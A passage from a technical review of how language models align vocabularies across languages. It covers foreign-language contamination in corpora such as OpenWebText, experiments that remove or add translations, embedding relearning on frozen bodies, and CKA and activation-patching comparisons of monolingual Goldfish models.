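|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 4.2 | 322,000 | 3,900 | 1,000 |
| Stories | 31 | 682,000 | 46,100 | 37,300 |
| Wikipedia | 11.8 | 983,000 | 102,900 | 28,000 |
| OpenWebText | 38 | 18.6 million | 1.6 million | 254,700 |
| CC-News | 76 | 201 million | 9.2 million | 4.4 million |
| C4 | 305 | 406 million | 2.6 million in the sample | 1.7 million in the sample |

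Foreign text makes up a tiny share of these datasets. OpenWebText has about 6.4 billion English tokens, and only 0.3% of the dataset is foreign. Nobody chose this foreign text, and the mix of languages can be unexpected. The most common foreign language in CC-News, for example, is Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens. C4 has 406 million foreign tokens even after filtering with a language classifier.

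Blevins and Zettlemoyer then read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Of the OpenWebText lines, 175 were wholly non-English, 4 mixed English with another language, 2 contained a translation and 1 was English with a foreign name. The other 18 had been flagged by mistake, of which 12 were plain English and 6 were noise. In Stories, 77 of the 200 had been flagged by mistake, many of them snippets of dialogue.

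Two translations in 200 lines is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If the same rate applied to Dutch and Italian tokens, OpenWebText would contain roughly 2,500 tokens of translated Dutch and 16,000 of translated Italian. These estimates exclude any translation inside a line that the classifier labeled as English.

Even small amounts of foreign text seem to matter. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested BERT, RoBERTa (a later version of BERT trained on much more text) and T5 (a Google model trained on C4) on dozens of languages. In one test, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its last hidden states to label words by part of speech. For the larger RoBERTa, accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of that language in the training text, and a much weaker one with its similarity to English. For the larger BERT, which had far less foreign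 text, the correlation was 0.31, and similarity to English mattered slightly more. For T5 it was only 0.13, partly because T5's tokenizer replaces many characters from other scripts with a placeholder.

They conclude that no model trained at this scale is truly monolingual. That seems right, but their tests measure how well models handle grammar and predict hidden words, so they don't show that RoBERTa stored any word pairs. The correlation may also overstate the effect of exposure, because languages that are common on the web tend to have more labelled sentences too, which improves the classifier.

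### How much Dutch, Italian and Swahili the tested models had seen

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, 40 GB of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they removed non-English pages and everything from Wikipedia, but a language detector still found about 10 MB of French. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English and 5 from English to French. The second score is slightly below that of word-by-word substitution using an automatically made dictionary, but it would be hard to reach without having learned some French words. De Vries and Nissim used the two smallest versions, which had probably learned less French.

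Some of this French appears in English articles. In one example from WebText, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says that the French *parfum* is somewhat better, which explicitly pairs an English word with its translation. A filter that removes whole pages leaves this sentence in, and a line-by-line classifier would label it English.

OpenWebText is an imitation of WebText that other people made from Reddit links. Its makers also removed non-English pages, using fastText, according to the description in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021). Blevins and Zettlemoyer found 2.5 million tokens of French in it. At about six bytes per token, that is 15 MB, close enough to WebText's 10 MB to make OpenWebText a reasonable guide to WebText.

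On that assumption, GPT-2 saw about 255,000 tokens of Dutch. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of 30,000, the word ranked 15,000th makes up about 6 in every million tokens, so GPT-2 would have seen it once or twice in Dutch and about ten times in Italian. A model is very unlikely to learn a translation from one or two occurrences, most of them without any English nearby. GPT-2 may have stored the translations of some common Dutch words, but that can hardly account for the 89% of Dutch pairs that de Vries and Nissim judged correct. The case is less clear for Italian, but GPT-2 had seen about six times as much Italian as Dutch, and the share of Italian pairs judged correct was no higher, at 85%.

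The English BERT that Artetxe and colleagues trained is a stronger case, because they trained it only on Wikipedia. In the copy of English Wikipedia that Blevins and Zettlemoyer examined, the classifier found 201,100 tokens of French, 15,200 of Greek, 6,700 of Hindi and 44 of Swahili. Language classifiers are unreliable for languages like Swahili, but even if this one missed 99% of the Swahili tokens, the model would have seen only about 4,400. With new Swahili token and position vectors, it still got 58.8% on XNLI, well above chance. Stored translations can't explain that score. The model is most likely to have stored translations of names, since an article on Munich usually gives *München* in its first sentence.

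Across the 14 languages other than English, the XNLI scores in the same figures have a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the amount of each language's text in English Wikipedia, as high as any correlation Blevins and Zettlemoyer found. Contamination could explain this, but so could differences in how much training the new vectors had. Artetxe and colleagues trained them on each language's own Wikipedia, and languages with a large Wikipedia, such as French, also appear more often in the English one.

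### Removing and adding translations

To find out what bilingual text contributes, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) began by measuring how much bilingual text was used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They divided the training text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and labelled the language of every token, which can detect a French quotation in an English paragraph. About 1.4% of the pieces contained both English and another language. They then used a multilingual sentence model to match sentences within these pieces, and found more than 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages.

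They also read 100 of the English–French pieces. Five were errors and 20 contained ordinary translations. Another 20 had looser connections, such as a summary in the other language, and 55 had none, such as a bibliography with French titles. Counting mixed-language text therefore overestimates the number of translations. Sentence matching misses some translations, because it can't find a single translated word like *parfum*.

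Languages with more pieces in that language alone also tended to have more pieces with translations (correlation 0.94). This complicates Blevins and Zettlemoyer's result, since a model that has seen more German has almost certainly seen more German translations.

Briakou and colleagues then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on samples of this text. They removed the pieces with translations, then all other mixed-language pieces, and finally everything labelled non-English, each time replacing what they removed to keep the total the same. The table gives average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian. Translations into English used no examples in the prompt and were scored with BLEU. Translations from English used five examples and were scored with chrF, which compares short strings of characters.

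| Training text | 1B, into English | 8B, into English | 1B, from English | 8B, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 47.7 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 44.7 |
| No mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 40.7 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

The small model lost more than half of its score into English when it lost the translations, which were only 0.5% of its training text. The larger one lost much less. (Briakou and colleagues also report 25.9 BLEU for the larger English-only model with five examples, but every score in that column repeats the one from the previous stage, so this is probably a copying error.)

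The 17.3 in the bottom row is the most surprising figure, because the model had supposedly seen only English, yet it translated from languages in the Latin script. Briakou and colleagues suspect that their filters missed some foreign text and that the model also used similarities between words. Both explanations are plausible. The training text had about 105 billion tokens, so if one in a thousand was foreign, the "English-only" model was trained on 105 million foreign tokens, more than five times as many foreign tokens as OpenWebText contains.

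In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added translations to mostly English training text. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on about 167 billion tokens. In most versions, these included 4.5 billion tokens of English sentences and their Chinese or Indonesian translations. One version placed each sentence next to its translation, and another used the same sentences with the English ones shuffled.

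| Training text | Indonesian to English (BLEU) | English to Indonesian (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| No added translations | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Indonesian and Chinese halves only | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Both halves, shuffled | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Translations side by side, spread throughout | 27.5 | 22.0 |
| Translations side by side, at the end | 35.4 | 35.9 |

Putting translations side by side helped a lot, though the shuffled sentences also improved translation into English. When all the translations came at the start of training, the model learned to translate and then completely lost the ability once they ran out. A few megabytes of Dutch near the end of training may therefore matter more than the same text at the beginning.

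Qorib and colleagues also trained models on only one direction. A model trained on English followed by Indonesian scored 44.2 from English to Indonesian and 0.07 from Indonesian to English. Testing it only from Indonesian to English would have missed its Indonesian vocabulary. They trained each model once, but most of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

A low translation score can also mean that the prompt failed to get the model to translate. When Briakou and colleagues wrote each language's name in that language in the prompt, such as "Français:", PaLM's average score from English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF, mostly because its output was now in the right language. PaLM's training text contains many translations in this format, so removing them takes away examples of the task as well as word pairs.

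Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained separate 1.35-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. Removing all mixed-language documents, about 2% of the text, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, and restoring only those that contained translations brought it back to 20.2. Without any mixed-language documents, the English–German model answered in German 43.6% of the time, down from 86.6%.

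The effect was smaller in the dictionary test, in which Shao and colleagues looked up 2,000 MUSE word pairs in the hidden states. In layer 12 of 24, P@1 fell from 68.7% to 55.1%, so more than half of the words still had the right nearest neighbour in models that had seen the two languages almost entirely in separate documents. Names probably account for some of these matches. The filter also passed any document in which less than about 1% of the text seemed to be in the other language, so a 1,000-word English article with a nine-word French quotation would have stayed in.

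Still, 55.1% is a lot, and a model can probably link "dog" and *Hund* even if the two words never appear together in its training data. An audit therefore has to count ordinary Dutch text as well as translations.

### Whether individual words need to appear with their translations

Qorib and colleagues also tested the model with no added translations on single words. They took words from Chinese and Indonesian test sentences and searched the training text for places where a word and its English translation occurred within the same 2,048 tokens. The model translated words with at least one such match correctly more often than equally frequent words without one. This would be expected if the model had learned word pairs from incidental translations, but it isn't proof, because words that appear near their translations may differ in other ways. For example, many are probably names or technical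 terms, which are easier to translate.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, found a much weaker connection. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, without deliberately adding translations, and saved 200 versions of it during training. Accidental translations made up between 0.24% and 1.61% of sentences, depending on the languages. For each word pair, they recorded when the model first translated it correctly. Three counts together explained only 8.7% of the variation in this timing: how often the word had occurred, how often its translation had, and how often the two had occurred within 150 characters of each other. The last explained about 3% of the total variation.

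The two studies addressed different questions. Körner and colleagues left out words that the model never learned, so they measured only what made learning faster. Half of their training text was also in languages other than English, which gave the model many chances to match words by how people use them. Chinese made up only about 0.1% of Qorib and colleagues' text. A direct translation may help much more when a model has seen so little of the second language, which is also the case for an "English" model like GPT-2.

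### Auditing the training text

A tester should begin by classifying the language of every line. Whole pages are too coarse, as WebText shows, and single words are too ambiguous, since *die* on its own could be an English verb or a German article. When Qorib and colleagues classified their "English" text word by word, the classifier labeled only 82% of it as English, and labeled more of it as Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, than as Arabic.

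The next step is to measure the classifier's errors. Reading 200 flagged lines shows how many are false alarms. To find out how many Dutch lines it misses, the tester can hide known Dutch lines of various lengths in the text and count how many it finds. The corrected estimate is

Dutch tokens = flagged tokens × share of flagged text that is really Dutch / share of hidden Dutch found.

If 90% of the 254,700 flagged tokens in OpenWebText were really Dutch and the classifier found 80% of the hidden lines, the corrected estimate would be about 287,000 Dutch tokens. Neither this correction nor reading a sample of lines labelled English can show that a collection contains no Dutch. If 3,000 random lines labelled English contained no Dutch, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, which in OpenWebText would be 6.4 million tokens, 25 times what the classifier found.

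The tester should also search the text for the word pairs in the dictionary test. Radford and colleagues did a similar check, looking for eight-word sequences from other tests in WebText. For translations, the tester has to look for pairs such as "dog" and *hond* close together, in either order. Some hits will be accidental. For example, the Dutch for "child" is *kind*, so a search for that pair finds "what kind of child". Running the same search with shuffled pairs shows how often accidental hits occur.

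The tester can then compare P@1 for pairs that occur together with P@1 for pairs of equally common words that don't. If the two are about the same, the model probably didn't learn its matches from translations, though it may still have learned them from separate Dutch and English text. Words that never occur in the training text are the most informative. If their new vectors match as well as the rest, stored translations are a poor explanation, unless the words are compounds or inflected forms of words that do occur.

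Testers cannot check a model's training text directly if its developers have kept it private. They can instead check an imitation of that text, such as OpenWebText, or ask the original model to translate the test words before they replace its vocabulary. Wrong translations are only weak evidence that the model had not seen the second language.

The strongest check is to train new models on filtered text, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer recommended. Filters miss some foreign text, so it is best to train several models with different known amounts of Dutch added, such as none, 250,000 tokens and 25 million, and relearn the Dutch vocabulary on each. If the Dutch vectors match their English translations equally well however much Dutch was added, the small amount that the filters missed is unlikely to explain the match. The Goldfish models, each trained on only one language, are a substitute that would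 need less compute.

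## Whether embeddings can align without stored translations

Suppose a researcher replaces each word in a large English text with its own invented code word, so that "the dog slept" becomes *wug blick dax* and "dog" is always *blick*. The researcher then freezes GPT-2's body, discards its vocabulary and relearns the embeddings on the coded text. GPT-2 can't have stored that *blick* means "dog", because *blick* was invented after its training ended. The vector for *blick* could still end up where the vector for "dog" used to be.

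To see why, write *c(w)* for the code word of *w*, and give each code word the old vector of its English original. The frozen body then receives the same vectors as for the English sentence, so it makes the same predictions:

p(c(wₜ) | c(w₁), …, c(wₜ₋₁)) = p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The loss on the coded text is then as low as GPT-2's original loss on English. Pretraining had already adjusted these vectors to work with this body, so further training would hardly move them. A run starting from random vectors might never find this arrangement. But if it did, P@1 would be close to 100% for a model with no stored translations, so a high P@1 alone can't prove that a model stored any.

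Coded English is easier than Italian, because each code word has exactly one English equivalent and the word order is the same. It is a useful control because its dictionary has no missing synonyms or word forms, and the model can't have learned the translations from foreign text in its training data.

### Relearning English itself

The experiment can use ordinary English instead of invented words, because once random vectors replace the old ones, "dog" is only a number in a vocabulary list. Artetxe and colleagues relearned English vectors this way for an English BERT, and the resulting model did poorly on English grammar. However, they used only three million sentences and didn't measure whether the new vectors had returned to the old positions.

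In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) ran a related experiment with even less text. They replaced the embeddings of RoBERTa and two other pretrained models with random ones, or shuffled them so that "dog" might get the old vector of "seven". They then trained the models on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. In some runs, they first trained the models on another 15 million tokens of ordinary English text. The models never got close to their original performance. Changes in word order, such as rearranging English phrases in the French or Japanese way, hurt performance much less.

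This failure is only weak evidence that a frozen English body couldn't recover the code. De Vries and Nissim trained their Italian vectors on about 14 GB of text, probably more than two billion tokens, over a hundred times as much as the failed experiment used. GLUE is also an indirect measure, because a model could put a third of its vocabulary back in the right place and still fail most of the tasks.

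### Fake English in jointly trained models

Other researchers have tested coded English on models that learn it together with ordinary English. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia text. They called the result Fake-English and trained a BERT model on both Fake-English and English. Then they trained the model on XNLI, the sentence-comparison task, in Fake-English only. It got 78.0% right in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, although the two had no words or word pieces in common.

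K and colleagues also trained models on English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, then repeated the training with Fake-English in place of English. This removed every shared word piece, including names and numbers, but lowered XNLI accuracy in the other language by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Thoroughly scrambling the word order in the pretraining sentences had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. When they replaced the Hindi text with randomly drawn Hindi words, keeping only each word's frequency, accuracy was 36.3%, barely better than guessing, so word frequencies alone are almost no help in aligning the two languages.

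In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) measured individual words, which none of the scores above do. They trained a very small BERT on an easy-to-read New Testament of 228,000 words. They made their fake English by adding 2,048 to every token's ID, which gave them a perfect dictionary of 2,048 pairs. The table shows P@1 averaged over both directions. Chance is about 0.05%.

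| Training | Input layer (%) | Layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88 | 79 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 40 | 9 |
| Much larger model | 63 | 47 |
| Much larger model, separate position vectors | 1 | 0 |
| Different half of the text for each language | 28 | 15 |
| Fake English in reverse word order | 1 | 0 |
| No training at all | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 88% to 28% when no sentence appeared in both languages is the most relevant result for embedding relearning, which also uses unrelated texts. But each half had only about 114,000 words, so the 28% is weak evidence of what would happen with billions of words.

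When the word order was reversed, the two vocabularies didn't match at all, although the model predicted the reversed text almost as well as before. This result is more puzzling, because every word still appears in the same sentences with the same neighbours. If words matched simply because they appear near similar words, the vocabularies should have matched well. Dufter and Schütze suspect that the cause is BERT's fixed position numbers. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed copy, whose position depends on the length of the sentence. Reversal also lowered accuracy in a larger experiment with real languages. XNLI accuracy in German fell from 57% to 41% when the pretraining text contained German backwards, while accuracy in Hindi, which was not reversed, hardly changed.

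Both studies show that vocabularies can align without stored translations or shared words. But in both, the body was trained on the two languages at once, so it could adapt to the coded text. Dufter and Schütze argue that a small model aligns two languages because it lacks the capacity to process each one separately, which would explain why their larger model did worse. A frozen body can only process the coded text with its existing weights, which might make alignment more likely or might make the text impossible to learn.

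### Word vectors from separate training runs

Separately trained vectors are a closer comparison, since neither training run uses text in the other language. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013), which made linear maps popular, fitted a map on 5,000 word pairs and tested it on the next 1,000 most frequent words. P@1 was 33% from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Training the English and Spanish vectors on several billion words raised P@1 to 53%. The "almost 90%" in the abstract is a P@5 and covers only the half or so of the test words on which the method was most confident.

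These scores are lower than later ones, but names couldn't raise them because Mikolov and colleagues removed every word with a capital letter. They also counted synonyms as errors, which could only lower the scores. In their view, English and Spanish words are arranged similarly because all languages describe the same world, where, for example, a cat is smaller than a dog.

The similarity between the arrangements of word vectors in different languages has limits. One way to test it is to link every word in each language to its nearest neighbours, forming a network. If the arrangements were the same, the two languages' networks would be identical apart from the words themselves. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) found that the networks didn't match even approximately for the word vectors Conneau and colleagues had used. The performance of methods that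 align vectors without a dictionary also depended heavily on the language pair, the similarity of the two training texts, and the settings used to train the vectors.

A single linear map may also fit some parts of the vocabulary poorly. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps to different neighbourhoods of the vocabulary, such as the words around "multivitamins". The further apart two neighbourhoods were, the more their maps differed. One could therefore expect relearned Italian vectors to match English well in some parts of the vocabulary and badly in others, even if shared structure fully explains the alignment.

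### Language models trained on one language each

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, then used MUSE dictionaries to fit orthogonal maps between them. On MUSE words not used to fit the maps, the mapped embedding tables did slightly better than fastText vectors with the same kind of vocabulary. BERT embedding tables for different languages can therefore have much the same arrangement even when the models share no parameters or training text.

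They also trained bilingual models in which each language had some layers of its own. With only the embeddings separate, average XNLI accuracy fell by 4.5 points. When six of the eight layers were also separate, accuracy for Russian and Chinese fell to about one third, no better than guessing. Shared layers seem to align languages more than shared vocabulary does, and embedding relearning shares all the layers.

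The most thorough test so far is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, from August 2026. It uses the Goldfish models, each trained on about 1,000 MB of text in one language. The main comparison covers all 36 pairs of nine languages, including English, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The models have the same design and 125 million parameters, but separate vocabularies. In a check of 5,000 lines from each of the eight non-English training texts, at most 0.1% of lines were English, or roughly 1 MB per model.

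#### How CKA compares two models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the rotation-independent score introduced earlier, compares how each model relates sentences to one another. Give both models the same *n* sentences, each in its own language, and subtract the average vector from each model's results. Then compute the dot product of every pair of sentences within each model:

Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ for the English model and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ for the German one.

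CKA is the cosine between these two tables of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This equals the matrix formula given earlier. Suppose the English model puts four sentences at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the German model puts their translations at (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The German points are the English points rotated by a quarter turn. Both tables are identical, so CKA is 1.

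Swapping the second and third German sentences means they no longer line up with their translations. The sum in the numerator falls from 8 to 4, and CKA falls to 0.5. CKA stays above zero because every sentence still has a positive dot product with itself. A raw CKA score therefore means little without the score for the same sentences in a random order.

#### Matched and shuffled sentences

For real sentences, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78 when sentences were paired with their translations and 0.17 after shuffling. These scores compare averages of each sentence's hidden states, with later words given more weight. For individual words, which an automatic tool matched across translated sentences, CKA was 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The per-pair sentence results in the paper's appendix average about 0.80 and 0.24, so the summary figures may be slightly inaccurate,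 but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* concludes that the gap can't come from the shared design of the models or from surface statistics of the text. The conclusion about design is convincing because shuffling leaves the models unchanged, but the one about surface statistics is less convincing. A sentence and its translation are usually similar in length and tend to contain the same numbers and names, and shuffling removes these similarities along with the similarity in meaning. The word-level scores, which are less affected by this problem, are also lower.

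Models trained on more text were more alike. Their CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB, although the two smallest sets of models also had fewer parameters. If length and punctuation explained the gap, tiny models should show most of it too.

Languages with similar grammar also produced more similar models. The rank correlation between CKA and a measure of grammatical difference was −0.64 across the 36 pairs, a decline we would expect if the alignment comes from shared structure. English and French scored 0.81 in the main results, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64, though the appendix gives a smaller contrast, 0.86 and 0.77. Matched sentences also scored higher than shuffled ones outside the Goldfish models. Five models with over a billion parameters each, made by different groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71 for matched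 sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

#### The map needs translations

CKA can show that a good map between two models may exist, but it doesn't provide one, so the study fitted an orthogonal map for each pair of languages on about 4,000 sentences and their translations. At the last layer, this map found the right translation of a new sentence among about 1,000 candidates 88.7% of the time. More flexible maps did worse, with 81.4% for an unrestricted linear map and 80.9% for a small neural network, although both put the vectors closer to their targets on average. An orthogonal map preserves the angles between sentence vectors, which cosine search depends on.

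Without a map between the English and German models' embeddings, retrieval found the right sentence 0.2% of the time, close to chance. The models therefore contain no link between their embeddings. They do arrange sentences similarly, which is why a map fitted on 4,000 translated sentences also worked on sentences outside the fitting data.

Embedding relearning uses no translated sentences, so training has to find a place for each Italian word among the English ones. The Goldfish results make it plausible that a good place exists, because a body trained on Italian would have developed a similar arrangement by itself, but they don't show that training can find it from Italian text alone.

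#### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

Similar geometry helps little if the German model can't use the mapped vectors. When de Vries and Nissim rotated their vectors from the small GPT-2 into the medium one, the vectors kept their nearest neighbours but the predictions became useless. The Goldfish study therefore used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with one from another run and measures how the output changes.

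The English model processed a sentence such as "The capital of France is", and the German model processed a sentence about a different country, such as *Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist*. The experimenters took the English hidden states at "France", rotated them with the map fitted earlier, and used them to replace the German model's states at *Japan*. They did this at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. ATrial counted as a success if the German model then gave *Paris* a higher probability than before. Thirty countries gave 870 combinations.

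The rotated English states succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model's own processing of *Frankreich*. Random vectors with the same statistics succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English states did worse. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

The paper describes this as flipping the German prediction, which is too strong, because raising the probability of *Paris* from 1% to 1.1% counts as a success even if *Tokio* remains the top answer. The 85% also comes from the starting layer that worked best for German, and with a fixed starting layer it was 79.7%. A stricter measure would require *Paris* to gain more than *Tokio*. The paper uses that measure to reject the unrestricted linear map, which raised the probability of both capitals, but uses the looser one for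 the rotation's main results.

Even so, the rotation was computed from averages over whole sentences, not fitted to this task, and it still carried information about a country that the German model could use. It also did better than random vectors on six other kinds of facts, although three of these sets were too small for a firm conclusion. For the continent of a country, the success rate was 53.3% with the rotation and 5.3% with random vectors. This is good evidence that models never trained on each other's language share structure, but the matching between their coordinate systems was supplied from outside.

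### What new embeddings can learn by themselves

The new embeddings also learn from the second-language text, and they might not need much from the trained body. Zhong and Andreas showed that trained embeddings can get a random frozen transformer to add long numbers. Trained embeddings might also get such a transformer to put *cane* near "dog".

There is a reason to think that any frozen body could help, even an untrained one. Skip-gram makes its predictions from dot products between its two tables of word vectors. If one rotates both tables by the same rotation *R*, nothing changes, because

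(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v.

Embeddings from separate runs can therefore end up in different orientations. A frozen transformer generally prevents this because its layers treat some directions differently from others, so rotating all the embeddings would change the predictions. The same is true of a random body. English and Italian vectors trained on the same random body might therefore settle into the same orientation, even though the body contains no information about either language. Experiments would have to test this, since training on a random body may produce vectors too poor to match at all.

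Network bodies trained on something other than language are an intermediate case. In 2020 Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on music, Java code or nested parentheses, then adjusted only the input and output embeddings to Spanish. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (Budnikov and Yamshchikov, 2025) reports that these networks predicted Spanish better than ones that started from random parameters. They were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, so the result may not hold for transformers.

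Budnikov and Yamshchikov ran similar tests with a transformer of 8 million parameters. They trained it on artificial languages made up only of opening and closing brackets of 250 types. In the simplest language, brackets have to close in the reverse of their opening order. In the second, they can close in any order. The third adds a rule about which types can occur in each stretch of 16 tokens. They then froze the body and trained new embeddings on 13 million tokens of English children's stories.

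The loss on English was 2.8 (a perplexity of about 16) after training on the simplest bracket language and 2.4 (about 11) after the most complex, compared with 1.2 (about 3) for a model trained fully on the stories. A body trained only on brackets could therefore support some English, though much less well than one trained on English. The study has no frozen random body for comparison, so it's unclear how much the brackets helped.

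Budnikov and Yamshchikov also tested what the new vectors contained by training simple classifiers to recognise properties of a word from its vector, such as whether it is a plural noun or a past-tense verb. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the classifiers averaged 0.68 to 0.70 with vectors from the bracket models and 0.84 with vectors from the model trained on English. So the bracket models' vectors encoded some grammar, even though the bodies of those models had not been trained on words. The vectors didn't divide English words into "opening" and "closing" ones, and Budnikov and Yamshchikov think that training had put the body's computations to new uses in more or less arbitrary ways.

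Word vectors that encode only grammatical class would get a poor dictionary score. If 10,000 of 30,000 Italian tokens are nouns, the nearest neighbour of "dog" would be a random noun, and it would be *cane* once in 10,000 times. A non-language body would have to support much finer distinctions to explain the matches found with GPT-2.

### Fixing the embeddings

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (May 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much trained embeddings contribute. The task was to mark the part of a sentence that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?" As described earlier, fixing all the embeddings except that of one separator symbol removed most of a pretrained body's advantage over a random one. The separate F1 scores show more clearly where the difference came from.

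| Parameters in the body | Pretrained, embeddings trained | Random, embeddings trained | Pretrained, embeddings fixed | Random, embeddings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 36.4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| 3.2 million | 39.6 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| 18.9 million | 43.6 | 25.5 | 30.5 | 27.8 |
| 56.7 million | 44.7 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 28.0 |

On a random body, training the embeddings didn't help. In the largest model, the score was 26.1 with trained embeddings and 28.0 with fixed ones. On the pretrained body, training them raised the score from 31.6 to 44.7. So the gain didn't come from the embeddings alone. They seem to have adapted the input so that the pretrained layers could use it better.

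The frozen layers therefore can't account for all of the 12 to 19 point gap with trainable embeddings. The embeddings alone can't account for it either, since they achieved nothing without the pretrained layers. For embedding relearning, this favours shared structure over the pure form of the third reading, on which the body contributes little beyond being a transformer. The evidence is only suggestive because the models are small, the task involves one language, and the pretrained models also had pretrained embeddings, which the random ones lacked.

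### Control tasks

Researchers face the same problem when they train a classifier, called a probe, to find out what a model's vectors contain. The probe might recognise verbs because the vectors mark them as verbs, or because it has memorised which words are verbs. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to distinguish these two cases. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always get label 3 and "sleep" label 8. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label.

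A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% right on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 3 points, so the 95% is poor evidence about what the model learned. A simpler probe that gets 90% and 50% would be more convincing.

The same idea applies to translation, where the control for a fitted map is to shuffle the dictionary, so that "dog" is paired with *tavolo* ("table"), and fit the map again. Any success the new map has on the shuffled pairs it was fitted to comes from its own flexibility. On held-out pairs, a map fitted on true translations should do well, while one fitted on shuffled pairs should do no better than chance.

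Embedding relearning trains the vectors themselves, so the control has to change the text. An experimenter could train new vectors on random sequences of Italian words with the right frequencies, as K and colleagues did for their bilingual models, and run the usual dictionary test. Any matches would come from word frequency or the way the test works, and the experimenter could subtract them from the real score.

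### Controls that would separate the three readings

The table lists the main controls and how each outcome bears on the three readings. In every control except the last, the experimenter trains new vectors on a frozen body and compares them with that body's English vectors. A random or non-language body has no English vectors, so the experimenter must train them first.

| Control | If translations match | If they don't match | Dictionary test |
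|---|---|---|---|
| Random body | The vectors can learn the matching during the test, without pretrained knowledge | The pretrained body contributes stored translations or shared structure | Not run in these studies |
| Body trained on music, code or brackets | General skill with sequences is enough, and the body needs no knowledge of words | The body has to learn from human language | Not run; Budnikov and Yamshchikov tested only word properties |
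| Language absent from the training text | Stored translations can't be the cause | Unclear: the languages may differ too much, or training may have failed | Not run with relearned embeddings; de Vries and Nissim checked pairs by hand, and GPT-2 had probably seen a little of both languages |
| Coded English | Stored translations can't be the cause | The training is too weak, so a failure with a real language means little | Run on whole vocabularies only with jointly trained models, by Dufter and Schütze and by Lee; Lee's test with a frozen body matched only single characters |
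| Fixed embeddings | The vectors can't have learned the matching during the test | The model may have no translations, or may keep them in its layers | Run on multilingual BERT by Gonen and colleagues, with few matches |

Gheini and colleagues found 55%, the closest thing to a dictionary score for a model with a frozen body, but they trained their new embeddings on translated sentences.

Coded English on small GPT-2 would be a good first experiment, because it needs no new pretraining and gives a reference point for the other results. If coded English scores 95% and Dutch, trained on the same amount of text, scores 60%, the differences between Dutch and English account for most of the Dutch errors. If coded English also scores only 60%, the training method is the limiting factor, and the Dutch result is about as good as that method allows. Repeating both experiments with a randomly initialized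 body would show how much of each score depends on pretraining.

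## Finding which parts of a model carry out translation

To find out how a model gets from "dog" to *cane*, researchers change part of its computation while it translates and measure what happens to the answer. A prompt can show only that the model translates the word correctly, and a dictionary test can show only that the two words have similar vectors.

### Information that a model doesn't use

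Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. Both are 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", but the later layers use only the first. A probe can tell the two words apart perfectly from the second number alone. Changing that number has no effect on the translation, while changing the first from 1 to 0 turns *cane* into *gatto*. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use. Nearest neighbours and the logit lens have the same weakness, because they too only read hidden states.

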